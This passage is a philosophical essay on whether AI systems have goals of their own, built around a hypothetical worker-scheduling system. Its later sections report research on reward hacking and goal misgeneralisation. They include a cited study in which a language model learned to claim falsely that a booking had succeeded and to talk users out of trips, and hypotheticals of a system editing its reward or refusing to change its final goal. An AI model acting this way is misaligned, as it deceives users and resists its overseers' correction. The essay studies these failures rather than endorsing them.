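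Without a bonus for training, the short-sighted learner would assign the extra shift, because the shift earns 10 units and training earns 6. Each later week yields 3 more units from a trained worker than from a tired one, so the discounted advantage of training is 7.3 units when three weeks remain afterwards, 5.1 when two remain and 2.7 when one remains. If the developer adds exactly these amounts to the reward for a training day, training scores 13.3, 11.1 and 8.7, compared with 10 for the shift. The short-sighted learner then books training when the far-sighted learner would, and switches to the shift when only one week remains. All the foresight comes from the developer, who had to work out the value of training in advance.

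On Butlin's view, only the far-sighted learner has a goal. His paper discusses imitation directly, but not a short-sighted learner with a bonus. That learner fails the second condition because its learning ignores the effects of its choices. Butlin draws a similar conclusion about systems that solve "multi-armed bandit" problems, which learn which of several options gives the highest reward when their choices don't change the situation.

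The imitator is a harder case, because instrumental value does help to explain what it does. It books training days because the far-sighted learner did, and that learner booked them because they improved later performance. Butlin replies that this link between training days and later performance affects the imitator only through the origin of its training data, and that describing the imitator in terms of instrumental value is an "interpretative gloss" on the function it learned to match. The same training would just as readily have taught it to copy a manager who chose by tossing a coin.

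An interpretationist will object, as with the lookup table, that things that behave identically should be treated the same way. Denying that the imitator has a goal doesn't improve predictions of its behaviour in the 1,300 situations.

The two histories do lead us to expect different behaviour in new situations. If the training provider replaced its course with a useless one and the developer resumed training, the far-sighted learner would learn to stop booking the course because it no longer raised output. The imitator could change only if someone gave it new correct answers. But this difference disappears if the developer has frozen both policies, and Butlin still counts the far-sighted learner as an agent then. Adaptability therefore can't be his whole reason for separating them.

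Copying creates another difficulty. Suppose the developer copies the far-sighted learner's parameters to a second server. It would be odd if the copy had no goal, since the same learning explains what it does. But that learning also indirectly explains the imitator's choices. Butlin could reply that the copy keeps the internal features that training shaped, whereas the imitator reproduces only the choices. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that having a goal depends partly on internal structure as well as on learning history.

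### Swampman

Philosophers test historical theories with the swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult human that emerges from a swamp by chance. The replica has no past, so it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent, and cites Millikan and Shea in support.

Many people find this hard to believe, because the swampman would duck if someone threw a stone at it and could explain why. A defender can point out that historical theories explain why a feature exists by its past effects, and a feature that arose by accident has no such explanation. These theories also imply that the swampman's heart has no function, even though it pumps well.

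A memory fault could in principle produce the equivalent for the scheduling system, by filling a blank network with exactly the far-sighted learner's parameters. The two networks would match in internal structure and behaviour and differ only in history, so an employer who swapped them would never notice. On Butlin's account, the accidental network has no goal, because it did not get its parameters by learning. Anyone who thinks that both networks have the goal must reject the historical requirement.

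An alternative to grounding goals in learning history is to look at what causes an output at the time, such as reasoning about its consequences. Butlin objects that this would not separate AlexNet from the Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. Even so, the two differ internally, since the Deep Q-Network estimates future reward and AlexNet computes probabilities for image labels. A theory based on what internal states represent might be able to use this difference without requiring a particular learning history.

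### An internal state that stands for the outcome

*Representationalism* about desire is a theory of this kind. On this view, a desire must involve an internal state that represents the outcome and helps cause behaviour directed at it. Neither training that encourages the outcome nor behaviour that suits it is enough.

Theories disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five proposed conditions: the state carries information about the world, causes behaviour, takes part in reasoning of the kind we recognise in people, has a structure that mirrors the structure of what it represents, and emerged from a selection-like process. They argue that language models meet all five. Only the selection condition concerns history, so a representationalist who drops it can attribute the same goal to the accidental network as to the original.

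Representing an outcome takes more than storing a value for the action that leads to it. The far-sighted learner stores 28.0 for the training day and 24.6 for the extra shift, and each value combines how much output the action leads to with how much that output is valued. Psychologists call choice by stored action values *habitual control*. In *goal-directed control*, the system separately represents how valuable each outcome is and which actions lead to it, then uses both to calculate what to do.

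If the employer decides in June that one type of task no longer matters, a system with goal-directed control needs to change only the value of that outcome, and can then work out new schedules for the rest of the year. A system with stored action values will keep steering the worker towards the old tasks until further training corrects its estimates. Psychologists run a similar test on animals by making a reward less valuable and watching whether the animal stops working for it. Researchers can also search a network directly for representations of a goal.

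According to Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Butlin (2023) argued that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a learned model act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires about as much for agency itself, defining an agent as something that can model the outcomes of its possible actions. A far-sighted learner that only stores action values would not count as an agent under that definition, although it does under Butlin's.

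### Agency in degrees

Dung thinks that a single threshold hides too much. He describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is the extent to which a system aims at certain states in many situations and maintains them against disturbance. Dung interprets "aims" in Dennett's way, and treats goal-directed control as a higher level of the same dimension.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to start acting without someone's intervention. It is greater in systems that rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
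- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else carrying out the action.
- *Planning* covers how far ahead a system can choose. The minimum is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which Dung takes from Butlin.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung's suggested standard includes having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

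A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. Among systems with some goal-directedness, one can score higher on planning and another on efficacy, and there may be no answer to which is more of an agent.

This helps answer the objection about identical behaviour. All three schedulers are goal-directed in the minimal sense, because the goal of high output over the year predicts what each will do. They also have the same efficacy, which depends on the employer. The software has almost no efficacy if a manager must read each schedule and decide whether to issue it, but a good deal if the schedule goes straight to the worker. The schedulers differ most clearly in planning, because only the far-sighted learner has the kind of learning that planning requires.

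Dung is less clear about the imitator than this suggests, because he also proposes that we can recognise long-term planning from behaviour, when a system consistently gives up short-term gains for a long-term goal. The imitator does that every time it books a training day. His claim that agency can have many origins, including evolution and design, is also in tension with his planning dimension, which requires learning. But the disagreement over the imitator concerns only one of five dimensions, and an employer can settle most practical questions about the software from the other four.

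### Language models after reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in existing text. This training resembles AlexNet's, because the text supplies the correct answer and the model's guess has no effect on what it reads next. Butlin therefore denied in a 2022 paper that such models are agents. A forum post, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, gives a similar reason, which is that this training offers a model no apparent incentive to act for benefits beyond a single prediction.

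Developers often train these models further by reinforcement learning, for example on ratings of their replies. The teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise a 2024 paper in which Butlin discusses the resulting models. A system meets his revised criterion if it can produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. A basic chatbot without this further training is a borderline case. Chatbots such as ChatGPT meet the criterion because they learned to choose each word for its contribution to a good reply, with the qualification that their training scored single replies rather than whole conversations.

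That qualification matters to an employer because a model with this training might open a message to the worker with an apology simply because apologies lead to replies that raters like. It would not have learned from the training to send a gentle message in March to raise output in December. To give the model a year-long goal this way, the developer would have to train it on simulated years, or at least on episodes long enough for such effects to appear.

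An AI system may also count as an agent because it learns through memory. Butlin accepts that the simulated characters built by Park and colleagues are agents, because their stored memories, reflections and lists of goals let them learn systematically which actions serve those goals. He is more confident about Reflexion, a design in which a system evaluates its own attempts and uses the lessons later. A scheduling system that kept notes on which messages had worked could qualify as an agent in the same way, even if the developer never changed the underlying model.

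Others are less willing to call such systems agents. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them, and that we shouldn't presume they can sustain coherent goals. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that an agent's actions and goals must both shape and be shaped by its accessible history, its range of adaptive responses and its environment. They conclude that language models are not agents yet. Dung's scores depend more on the set-up. A chatbot that waits for a prompt and only returns text lacks autonomy and efficacy, whereas one with access to the rota and the worker's email has some efficacy.

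A system may have a goal without having a desire. Butlin uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on radios, though he sees no value in having them on. Butlin argues that such a state is a desire only if the system uses it in practical reasoning, and acquires and revises its desires through processes that tend to make them coherent. Park's characters fail the second requirement because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories. A scheduling agent told to "raise output" and "protect the worker's rest" would also fail it if the two instructions conflicted and only the employer could revise them.

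Representationalists can draw the opposite conclusion from the same design, because a sentence in the agent's memory describes an outcome and affects what the agent does, and some philosophers count that as a desire. They can also ask whether Butlin's requirements are necessary for desire or only typical of human desires. Butlin's forthcoming chapter "Desire in AI" will give arguments on both sides, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

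Applying a historical account to language models also requires identifying which thing has the history. Another abstract on Butlin's PhilPeople page, for a co-authored paper, proposes several candidates for the mind associated with a language model, including a "virtual instance" and a persona. In the example, reinforcement learning shaped the parameters that every customer's copy shares, while the record of this worker belongs to one running instance. If the developer trained the model to give good replies and the instance learned from its notes how to raise this worker's output, the model and the instance could have different goals.

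## What would make a goal the system's own

Even if the scheduling and coaching system has the goal of achieving a high total of logged output, the employer could think that the goal is the employer's and the software only carries it out. Whether that is right depends on what "own" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

A goal is a system's own in the *guiding* sense if it is located in the system and steers what the system does. Scheduling software fails this test if a manager picks every shift and uses the software only to send out the schedule.

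A goal is the system's own in the *independent* sense if it persists when the operator's instructions change. If the employer announces that quality now matters more than the number of tasks, a system that keeps maximising the number has an independent goal, which the employer will see as a fault. A system that cannot receive the announcement is independent only in a trivial sense. Independence is more interesting when a system registers the new instruction and still pursues the old goal.

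A goal is the system's own in the *endorsed* sense if the system would approve of it on reflection, knowing what it involves and where it came from. It is the system's own in the *grounded* sense only if it is based on something that is good or bad for the system itself, as hunger is based on an animal's need for food.

Whether a smoker's craving is "really theirs" depends on which sense we choose. The craving guides what the smoker does and persists despite the doctor's orders, but the smoker may wish it gone, and satisfying it damages their health.

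### The argument from origin

Many people would deny that the system has any goal of its own because of where the goal came from. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A designer put the goal into the system.
2. If someone else put a goal into a thing, the goal is not that thing's own.
3. So the goal is not the system's own.

The first premise fits language-model agents best, because users supply their goals. Goldstein and Levinstein say this makes the desires we attribute to such agents "parasitic on explicit instructions". If the employer types "maximise this worker's output over the year", the goal was clearly the employer's first. But Goldstein and Levinstein add that the agent's behaviour also reflects its original training on text, its later fine-tuning and the developer's standing instructions, with no clear ranking among them. An agent might soften every criticism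 of the worker because of its fine-tuning, though nobody at the employer or the developer chose that.

With reinforcement learning, the first premise is true only if the learned goal matches something that a person intended, which it may not.

The second premise relies on a distinction between original and derived purposes. A hammer's purpose is *derived*, because it comes only from the people who make and use hammers. A purpose is *original* if it doesn't come from anyone else. Berkich (2018) discusses the same distinction for agency in *Machine Intentions*. Sceptics hold that a robot's actions merely extend its designer's agency, even when they surprise the designer.

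The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that machines can never be original agents. On her account, an agent must be able to form intentions, which means thinking, with approval, "I shall do this". That requires a first-person perspective, which no third-person description can replace. For example, Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker thought that a program only transforms third-person information by fixed rules, and that no amount of such information can give it a first-person perspective.

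Berkich replies that people often act intentionally without thinking about themselves. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" would lose the seconds he needed to escape. On Donald Davidson's rival account, an action is intentional if a favourable attitude to some outcome and a belief about how to reach it cause the action in the right way. The condition "in the right way" excludes flukes. Suppose a passenger who wants to fly to London, England, boards a plane for London, Ontario, and a hijacker diverts it to England. The passenger's desire and belief caused him to board, but he got what he wanted only by accident.

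Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. It suits a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disc. A machine that learns is more like a car that recuts its own disc according to whether it is getting closer to its destination, so the designer needn't know what the final disc will look like.

This is a good reply to the claim that designers determine everything a machine does. It is less effective against the argument from origin, because the car may find its own route to a destination the designer chose. Similarly, the scheduling system learned by itself that training days raise output in the long run, but the developer chose to reward output.

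### Goals from evolution and upbringing

People did not choose all their goals either. Hunger, fear and attachment to our children came from evolution. A defender of the second premise can answer that evolution isn't *someone*. Nobody wanted us to eat before we wanted to ourselves, so we did not borrow the goal from anyone.

Upbringing is a harder test because parents do have goals for their children. Suppose two parents want their daughter to become a doctor and encourage her for twenty years, and at thirty she wants nothing more than to practise medicine. Most of us would say that this is her goal, and we might explain that she has thought about it and would carry on even if her parents changed their minds. Those reasons, endorsement and independence, can hold no matter who had the goal first.

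A defender could restrict the premise to goals that someone installs deliberately and with certainty of success, which parents can't do. Philosophers have invented cases that remove this difference.

### Manipulation cases

De Marco and Cyr survey these cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Philosophers devised them to test whether anyone can be morally responsible in a *deterministic* universe, one in which the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. The cases also bear on ownership, because each victim acts on motives that someone else selected. John Martin Fischer has suggested that our reactions to the cases reflect how autonomous we think the victim is, and he thinks responsibility doesn't require autonomy.

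In Alfred Mele's zygote case, a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of the universe to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. In another of Mele's cases, Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth when she goes to bed. Overnight, psychologists erase her values and implant a killer's. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, finds on reflection that the desire fits her values, and kills him.

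Derk Pereboom uses a series of four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning selfish just before he decides.
2. They program him in advance to reason this way.
3. He grows up in a selfish society that teaches him to.
4. He comes to reason this way in an ordinary deterministic world, without any manipulators.

Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases is relevant to responsibility, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, where he is manipulated, he isn't responsible in the last, where he is ordinary. Michael McKenna runs the series backwards. He argues that we should start undecided about the ordinary Plum and therefore end up undecided about the manipulated one. The series itself gives no reason to start from one end rather than the other.

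Training the scheduling system resembles Diana's work, because the developer shapes the system before there is any agent to interfere with. Retraining the running system in August to value hours worked instead of output would be closer to what happened to Sally.

The second premise treats both kinds of intervention alike, but many philosophers do not. *Zygote Argument Remixed* considers versions of the story in which Ernie's parents conceive him with intentions as specific as Diana's. If we already have a general argument that responsibility is compatible with determinism, the parents' intentions seem irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible thirty years later. Cova reports in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases fail to support the argument built on them. The philosopher Mickelson thinks Ernie's problem is that he did not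 create himself. By that standard the employer's goals aren't the employer's own either, so the argument from origin would no longer separate software from people.

Sally's case seems to give the second premise more support only if we keep the psychologists in it. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Anyone who thinks that Sally's new values aren't hers will probably think the same about Natalie's, although nobody put them there. Both women changed suddenly and had no chance to influence the change. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes "bypassing" views, which explain Sally's case partly by how she acquired her new attitudes: the process bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. An untrained network has no such capacities, so its first training can't bypass them.

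Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, proposes a condition that also doesn't disqualify the newly trained system. Roughly, people are not responsible for an act if they do it only because recent manipulation reversed their values without their consent, provided that they were responsible for the old values, which were long-standing and ruled out even wanting to do it. The condition excludes one kind of past but doesn't require an agent to have a past. Mele takes no position on "instant agents", such as an adult body that lies unconscious for years, receives a complete psychology and lives for one minute. A scheduler that starts work on Monday with its goal already in place is more like this agent than like Sally.

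In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's approach to reach a conclusion closer to the argument from origin. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities usually required for moral agency would lack autonomy because it was engineered. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) makes the same argument. Mele's condition alone does not establish this, since a robot that never had other values has not lost any. The argument also needs the claim that designing an agent's values from the outset damages its autonomy as much as replacing them later, and the zygote case leaves that claim in dispute.

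Retraining might affect whether a goal is a system's own, even if the system is fairly simple. Mele imagines manipulators giving a nasty child's values to Mickey, a nice little boy who isn't yet responsible for anything. McKenna thinks a child's starting values are "dumb luck", so it can't matter how the child got them. Mele disagrees, partly because Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and so had some control over his earlier values. A reinforcement learner also adjusts to the consequences of its choices, though it is doubtful whether this gives it any control over its values.

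### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt held that a desire's origin makes no difference. In a passage that Mele quotes, he says that if someone acts on a desire without reservations and is "wholeheartedly behind it", then as far as responsibility goes, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds that the person's desires and attitudes must be fairly well integrated, since otherwise they aren't "genuinely his". On this account, the daughter's wish to be a doctor is her own if she stands behind it, and a craving that the smoker wants to be rid of is not the smoker's own.

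The far-sighted learner can't meet this condition, because it has action values but no attitude towards pursuing output. Asking what it *would* endorse on reflection doesn't help, because we would first have to give it a capacity for reflection, and its answer could depend on which capacity we gave it.

A language-model agent can at least say whether it approves of its target. If asked, it might say that it fully supports raising the worker's output, but that statement alone is weak evidence, as Luna's blog post was. To count as endorsement in Frankfurt's sense, the approval would have to fit with the agent's other attitudes and affect its choices. An agent that says it supports both higher output and more rest, then follows whichever the manager mentioned last, has not endorsed either.

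Frankfurt's account also implies that Sally's murderous desire is her own, since she reflects on it and finds nothing against it. Mele regards cases like hers as counterexamples to the view that only an agent's present condition matters. The same worry arises if a developer trains a system to pursue output and also to approve of pursuing it. Parents instil approval too, but their children sometimes reflect and reject what they were taught. If nothing the system learned about the effects of its goal could change its approval, it would be odd to call that approval a result of reflection.

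### Changing a final goal

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Engineers usually mean that a machine operates without human guidance. Philosophers, following Kant, mean the capacity to "give oneself the law", which includes deciding what one's goals will be. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others hold that a rational artificial agent won't have this second capacity. Totschnig calls their reasoning the *finality argument*. A rational agent judges every possible action by its present final goal, including changing that goal. Changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve the present one, so the agent will keep it.

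In the training-day example, a system would protect whichever goal it started with. Suppose a system that pursues output over the whole month could rewrite itself to pursue only this week's output. It would not make the change, because the rewritten system would assign the extra shift, which the present system values at 24.6 units, compared with 28.0 for the training day. A system that already pursues only this week's output would not make the opposite change, because it would then book the training day and lose 4 of this week's 10 units.

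People sometimes abandon the projects they built their lives around. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left us with competing drives, so we never had a truly final goal, whereas an artificial agent could have one.

Totschnig objects that an agent's goal depends on how the agent understands the world, starting with what the goal means. In a scenario Bostrom made famous, a very powerful AI with the goal of making paper clips converts the whole universe into them. But the AI would have to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. A technical definition wouldn't remove the problem, because it would rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released, would have to decide whether to give up or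 to look for what the person who gave the order would have wanted.

Suppose a worker starts to log every task as three smaller ones. A system told to raise "output" then has to decide whether three entries are three units of output, which the word alone doesn't settle. Totschnig thinks that an agent that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for all practical purposes, determining its own goal. That seems too generous here, because an employee who works out what the boss meant by "output" has interpreted an instruction but hasn't yet chosen a goal.

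Totschnig's second point is that an agent with a general understanding of the world would ask whether its goal was valid. It would know that a goal has force only because it serves some value, and would adopt only goals that its values supported. Such an agent would be fully autonomous, but the argument assumes that an agent's motivation follows its judgements about value. Defenders of the finality argument can reject that assumption. A person may judge that revenge is pointless and still want it, and an AI might understand that nothing justifies making more paper clips and still make them. Totschnig has shown that a rational agent could change its final goal if it were built to be moved by such judgements. Whether a particular system is moved by them depends on its design and training.

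The finality argument also applies only to an agent that has one well-defined final goal and can compare possible changes to itself. The scheduler only chooses shifts, breaks and training days, so it neither protects its goal nor considers giving it up. Totschnig excluded the systems of 2020 from his argument because their understanding of the world covered one domain and stayed fixed while they operated. That describes the far-sighted learner well, but it is less true of a language-model agent, which can discuss what the output is for and take in new facts during a session.

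### Self-maintenance

According to a view from biology, a goal is a system's own only if the system has something at stake, so being able to choose goals isn't enough either. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* quotes a definition of minimal agency by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in which an agent is distinct from its environment, acts in it by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. These three and the biologist Johannes Jaeger hold that a system sets norms for itself only by keeping itself in existence.

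A bacterium that stops taking in food falls apart. Its existence is *precarious*, meaning that it would end without the bacterium's own continual activity. This is why finding sugar counts as success for the bacterium, whatever an observer wants from it. Popa calls this kind of self-maintenance *constitutive autonomy*, and calls pursuing goals in an environment without human intervention *behavioural autonomy*.

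The scheduling system has only behavioural autonomy. A year of bad schedules wouldn't make its parameters decay. The employer might cancel the contract, but even while the contract lasts, the software depends on the developer's staff and the data centre to keep running.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can reply that people have goals that don't help to maintain them. A hunger striker risks death for a cause, and the cause is still the striker's own. Defenders of the biological view can answer that the striker is still a living thing with something to lose, so self-maintenance may be necessary for having goals even if not every goal serves it.

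The other reply is that machines could be precarious too. An engineer could build an agent that would stop running unless it earned the money for its own computing and repaired its own code. Berkich reports that Baker herself later came to think that an object has no "ontological deficiency" just because it was made for a purpose. She pointed out that technology is blurring the line between artefacts and natural things, citing computer programs that mutate, reproduce and compete, and rats that scientists steer through implanted electrodes.

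Someone who accepts the biological view must say how much self-maintenance is enough. Software could meet the condition soon if earning money for a server counts, but probably can't if the system must physically produce its own parts. Even if an agent maintained itself, its goal would be grounded in its own good only if shutting down were bad *for it*, which depends on whether it has interests.

### Human goals as part of artificial agency

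Popa accepts that AI systems can have minimal agency, but argues that human goals are part of what that agency is. A system may set sub-goals and learn things its designers didn't know, but its overall goals still belong to the people who research, design and approve it. Popa's example is software that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. We can make sense of the overestimate only by knowing that the designers want people to seek help. The same would hold for artificial organisms that could reproduce, because scientists might have given them that ability simply to save the cost of building each generation.

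This explains why such systems exist, but not which goals they have. A sheepdog may exist only because a farmer wanted help with the flock, but its hunger is still its own. Popa allows that animals have survival and reproduction as goals. If that includes animals bred for human purposes, then having a designer doesn't prevent a system from having goals of its own. Popa would then need something like the biological view to explain how these animals differ from AI systems.

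Popa is mainly concerned with the *responsibility gap*: when a machine causes harm through learned behaviour that nobody programmed, it can seem that nobody is to blame. Suppose a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child. Popa traces the failure to the design, which should have included a safety norm as well as the aim of entertaining the child. By the same reasoning, the developer should answer for a scheduler that exhausts the worker. But we can hold the developer responsible without deciding whose goal the scheduler pursues, just as we hold owners responsible for dogs that bite.

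Popa's claim is hardest to defend when a system pursues something nobody wanted. Suppose the employer and the developer both wanted finished work, but training leaves the scheduler pursuing a high number of log entries. Popa can rightly say that the scheduler has failed to serve their goal. But the goal that guides it isn't theirs, so it belongs either to nobody or to the system itself, at least in the guiding sense.

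The table applies the four senses to two versions of the worker system: the far-sighted learner with a frozen policy, and a language-model agent that receives its objective in the employer's prompt.

| Sense of "own" | Far-sighted learner | Language-model agent | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Yes | Yes, at least within a session | Behaviour or learning history is enough for a goal, and the agent behaves steadily enough to have one |
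| Independent | Yes, but trivially if it can't receive new instructions | No for the prompted objective; possibly for tendencies from fine-tuning | The developer doesn't retrain either system |
| Endorsed | No | Unclear | Approval must fit the agent's other attitudes and affect its choices; critics of Frankfurt also require a suitable history |
| Grounded | No | No, as such agents are usually built | The goal must rest on the system's own good; on the biological view, this requires self-maintenance |

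## How a learned goal departs from the operator's objective

If a scheduler pursues log entries when the employer and the developer both wanted finished work, the developer may have chosen a reward that didn't match the objective. Or the reward may have been right, but training still produced a policy with a different goal. A better reward would help only in the first case.

### Logged tasks instead of useful work

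AI researchers call a mismatch between the reward and the objective *reward misspecification*. Suppose the scheduling and coaching system can also send a message asking the worker to log every email and phone call as a separate task. The log then grows by 12 entries a week, but the extra logging cuts useful work to 5 units a week. Over the four weeks of the training-day example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the message scores 12 × 3.439, or about 41.3, against 28.0 for the training day. The system therefore sends the message, although the discounted useful work over those weeks is only about 17.2. The message also scores higher when only this week counts, by 12 to 10, so lengthening the horizon from one week to four doesn't correct the mismatch.

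Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already had safety training, on a reward with a similar flaw. The reward was a thumbs up or thumbs down from simulated users. In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and over a few rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

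The researchers then had a second model discard harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model steered users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. An employer who forbade splitting tasks in the log might face the same problem, because any way of inflating the count that the rule missed would still increase the reward.

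Choosing a reward like this is a mistake, whether or not the resulting system has a goal. On Butlin's account it does, but an interpretationist would want to know what the system does when the worker refuses to split tasks. If it finds another way to raise the count, the goal of raising the count explains its behaviour, but if it sends the same message every week regardless, it has only a bad habit that its makers rewarded by accident.

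### What went with the reward in training

Suppose the developer replaces the count with an accurate measure of useful work, but in the simulation the worker always does the most useful work in the weeks with the most desk time. A policy that maximises desk time then receives exactly as much reward as one that maximises useful work. The two policies act differently when the system manages a real worker who solves problems on long walks. If the system has learned to maximise desk time, it will competently plan a schedule that leaves no room for the walks.

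*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*. This occurs when an agent in a new kind of situation keeps its abilities but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise something other than the reward it trained on. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward misspecification, in which the unwanted behaviour scores highly. The developer could therefore check for it by computing the training reward on the real worker's data. The system that maximises desk time would score badly, while the system that inflates the log would score well.

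The best-known of these experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, which was 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin still had some influence on the agents, since they missed it less often than the researchers calculated for an agent that couldn't see it.

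When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at reaching it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the usual corner.

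The developer of the scheduler could likewise add simulated workers who do their best work away from the desk, but would first have to suspect that desk time was the problem. The developer could also let the system learn from new situations without scoring them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE generalised correctly to the coin after it continued learning in the test levels without any information about rewards.

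An agent can also come to treat a useful means as an end. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. A scheduler trained on simulated firms that were always short of skilled staff might keep booking training days after the worker had no further use for them.

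It can be difficult to say exactly what such a system has learned to pursue. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour in ordinary levels, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, which favours "move right". But training had also produced a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. If the same happened in the scheduler, the learned value estimates would mislead a developer about what the policy was going to do.

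I think goal misgeneralisation gives the clearest examples of goals that nobody gave the system. Langosco and colleagues build goal-directedness into their formal definition. A path through a grid counts as goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward and is more likely to be produced by an agent heading for some square than by a device following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever it faces. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the goal's old position came from an agent, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths by rule, not from trained networks, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

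The developer of the desk-time scheduler made an error in choosing the simulated workers. But neither the developer nor the employer wanted more desk time, and the reward didn't measure it. If the system adapts its schedules to keep the worker at the desk, it has a goal of its own in the guiding sense, and calling that goal "the developer's error" doesn't help predict the next schedule.

### Reward as the goal

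A system might also learn to pursue the reward itself. Suppose the reward is a number in a database that the system can edit. A system with this goal would change the number, even if its makers had chosen an excellent measure of useful work.

In *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, gives the main argument for expecting training to make an AI system care more about reward. He argues that training will sometimes put a system in situations where its goal and the reward conflict. If the system pursues its own goal in those situations, it will score lower than one that cares only about reward, and training will then adjust it to care more about reward. The argument applies to systems capable enough to understand how their developer scores them.

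Kokotajlo also lists objections. The scoring might be so accurate that no conflicts arise in training. People and organisations don't usually end up with such a goal, except perhaps drug addicts. It is also unclear what the goal would amount to after training, when nobody computes rewards any more, so he distinguishes wanting to receive reward from wanting to do whatever training would have rewarded. A scheduler with a frozen policy could still do what training would have rewarded. He is very uncertain which goals advanced systems will have, and thinks some may have nothing to do with reward, such as goals a language model absorbed from the text it first learned from.

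In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues, against the usual view, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not involve any thought of reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reinforce a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and bin it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no motive to press it, because training never strengthened any plan about buttons. By the finality argument, it even has a reason not to press it, since doing so could turn it into a robot that no longer collects rubbish.

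Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only from reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, an agent that seeks red things will do as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but most people don't make that their main aim.

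Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The scheduler would be one if it preferred raising the number in the database to doing useful work that would never be recorded there. Whether it learns to do this depends partly on what it tries in training. Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to find the reward-maximising policy, but only if the system tries every action in every situation. Turner points out that a system learning in the real world can't do that without destroying itself. But the far-sighted learner trains on a simulated worker and has only 1,300 situations to cover. If editing the log were one of its actions, and the simulator calculated reward from the log, it would eventually find that editing produced the most reward. Without such an action, it would have no occasion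 in training to learn to prefer the number to the work.

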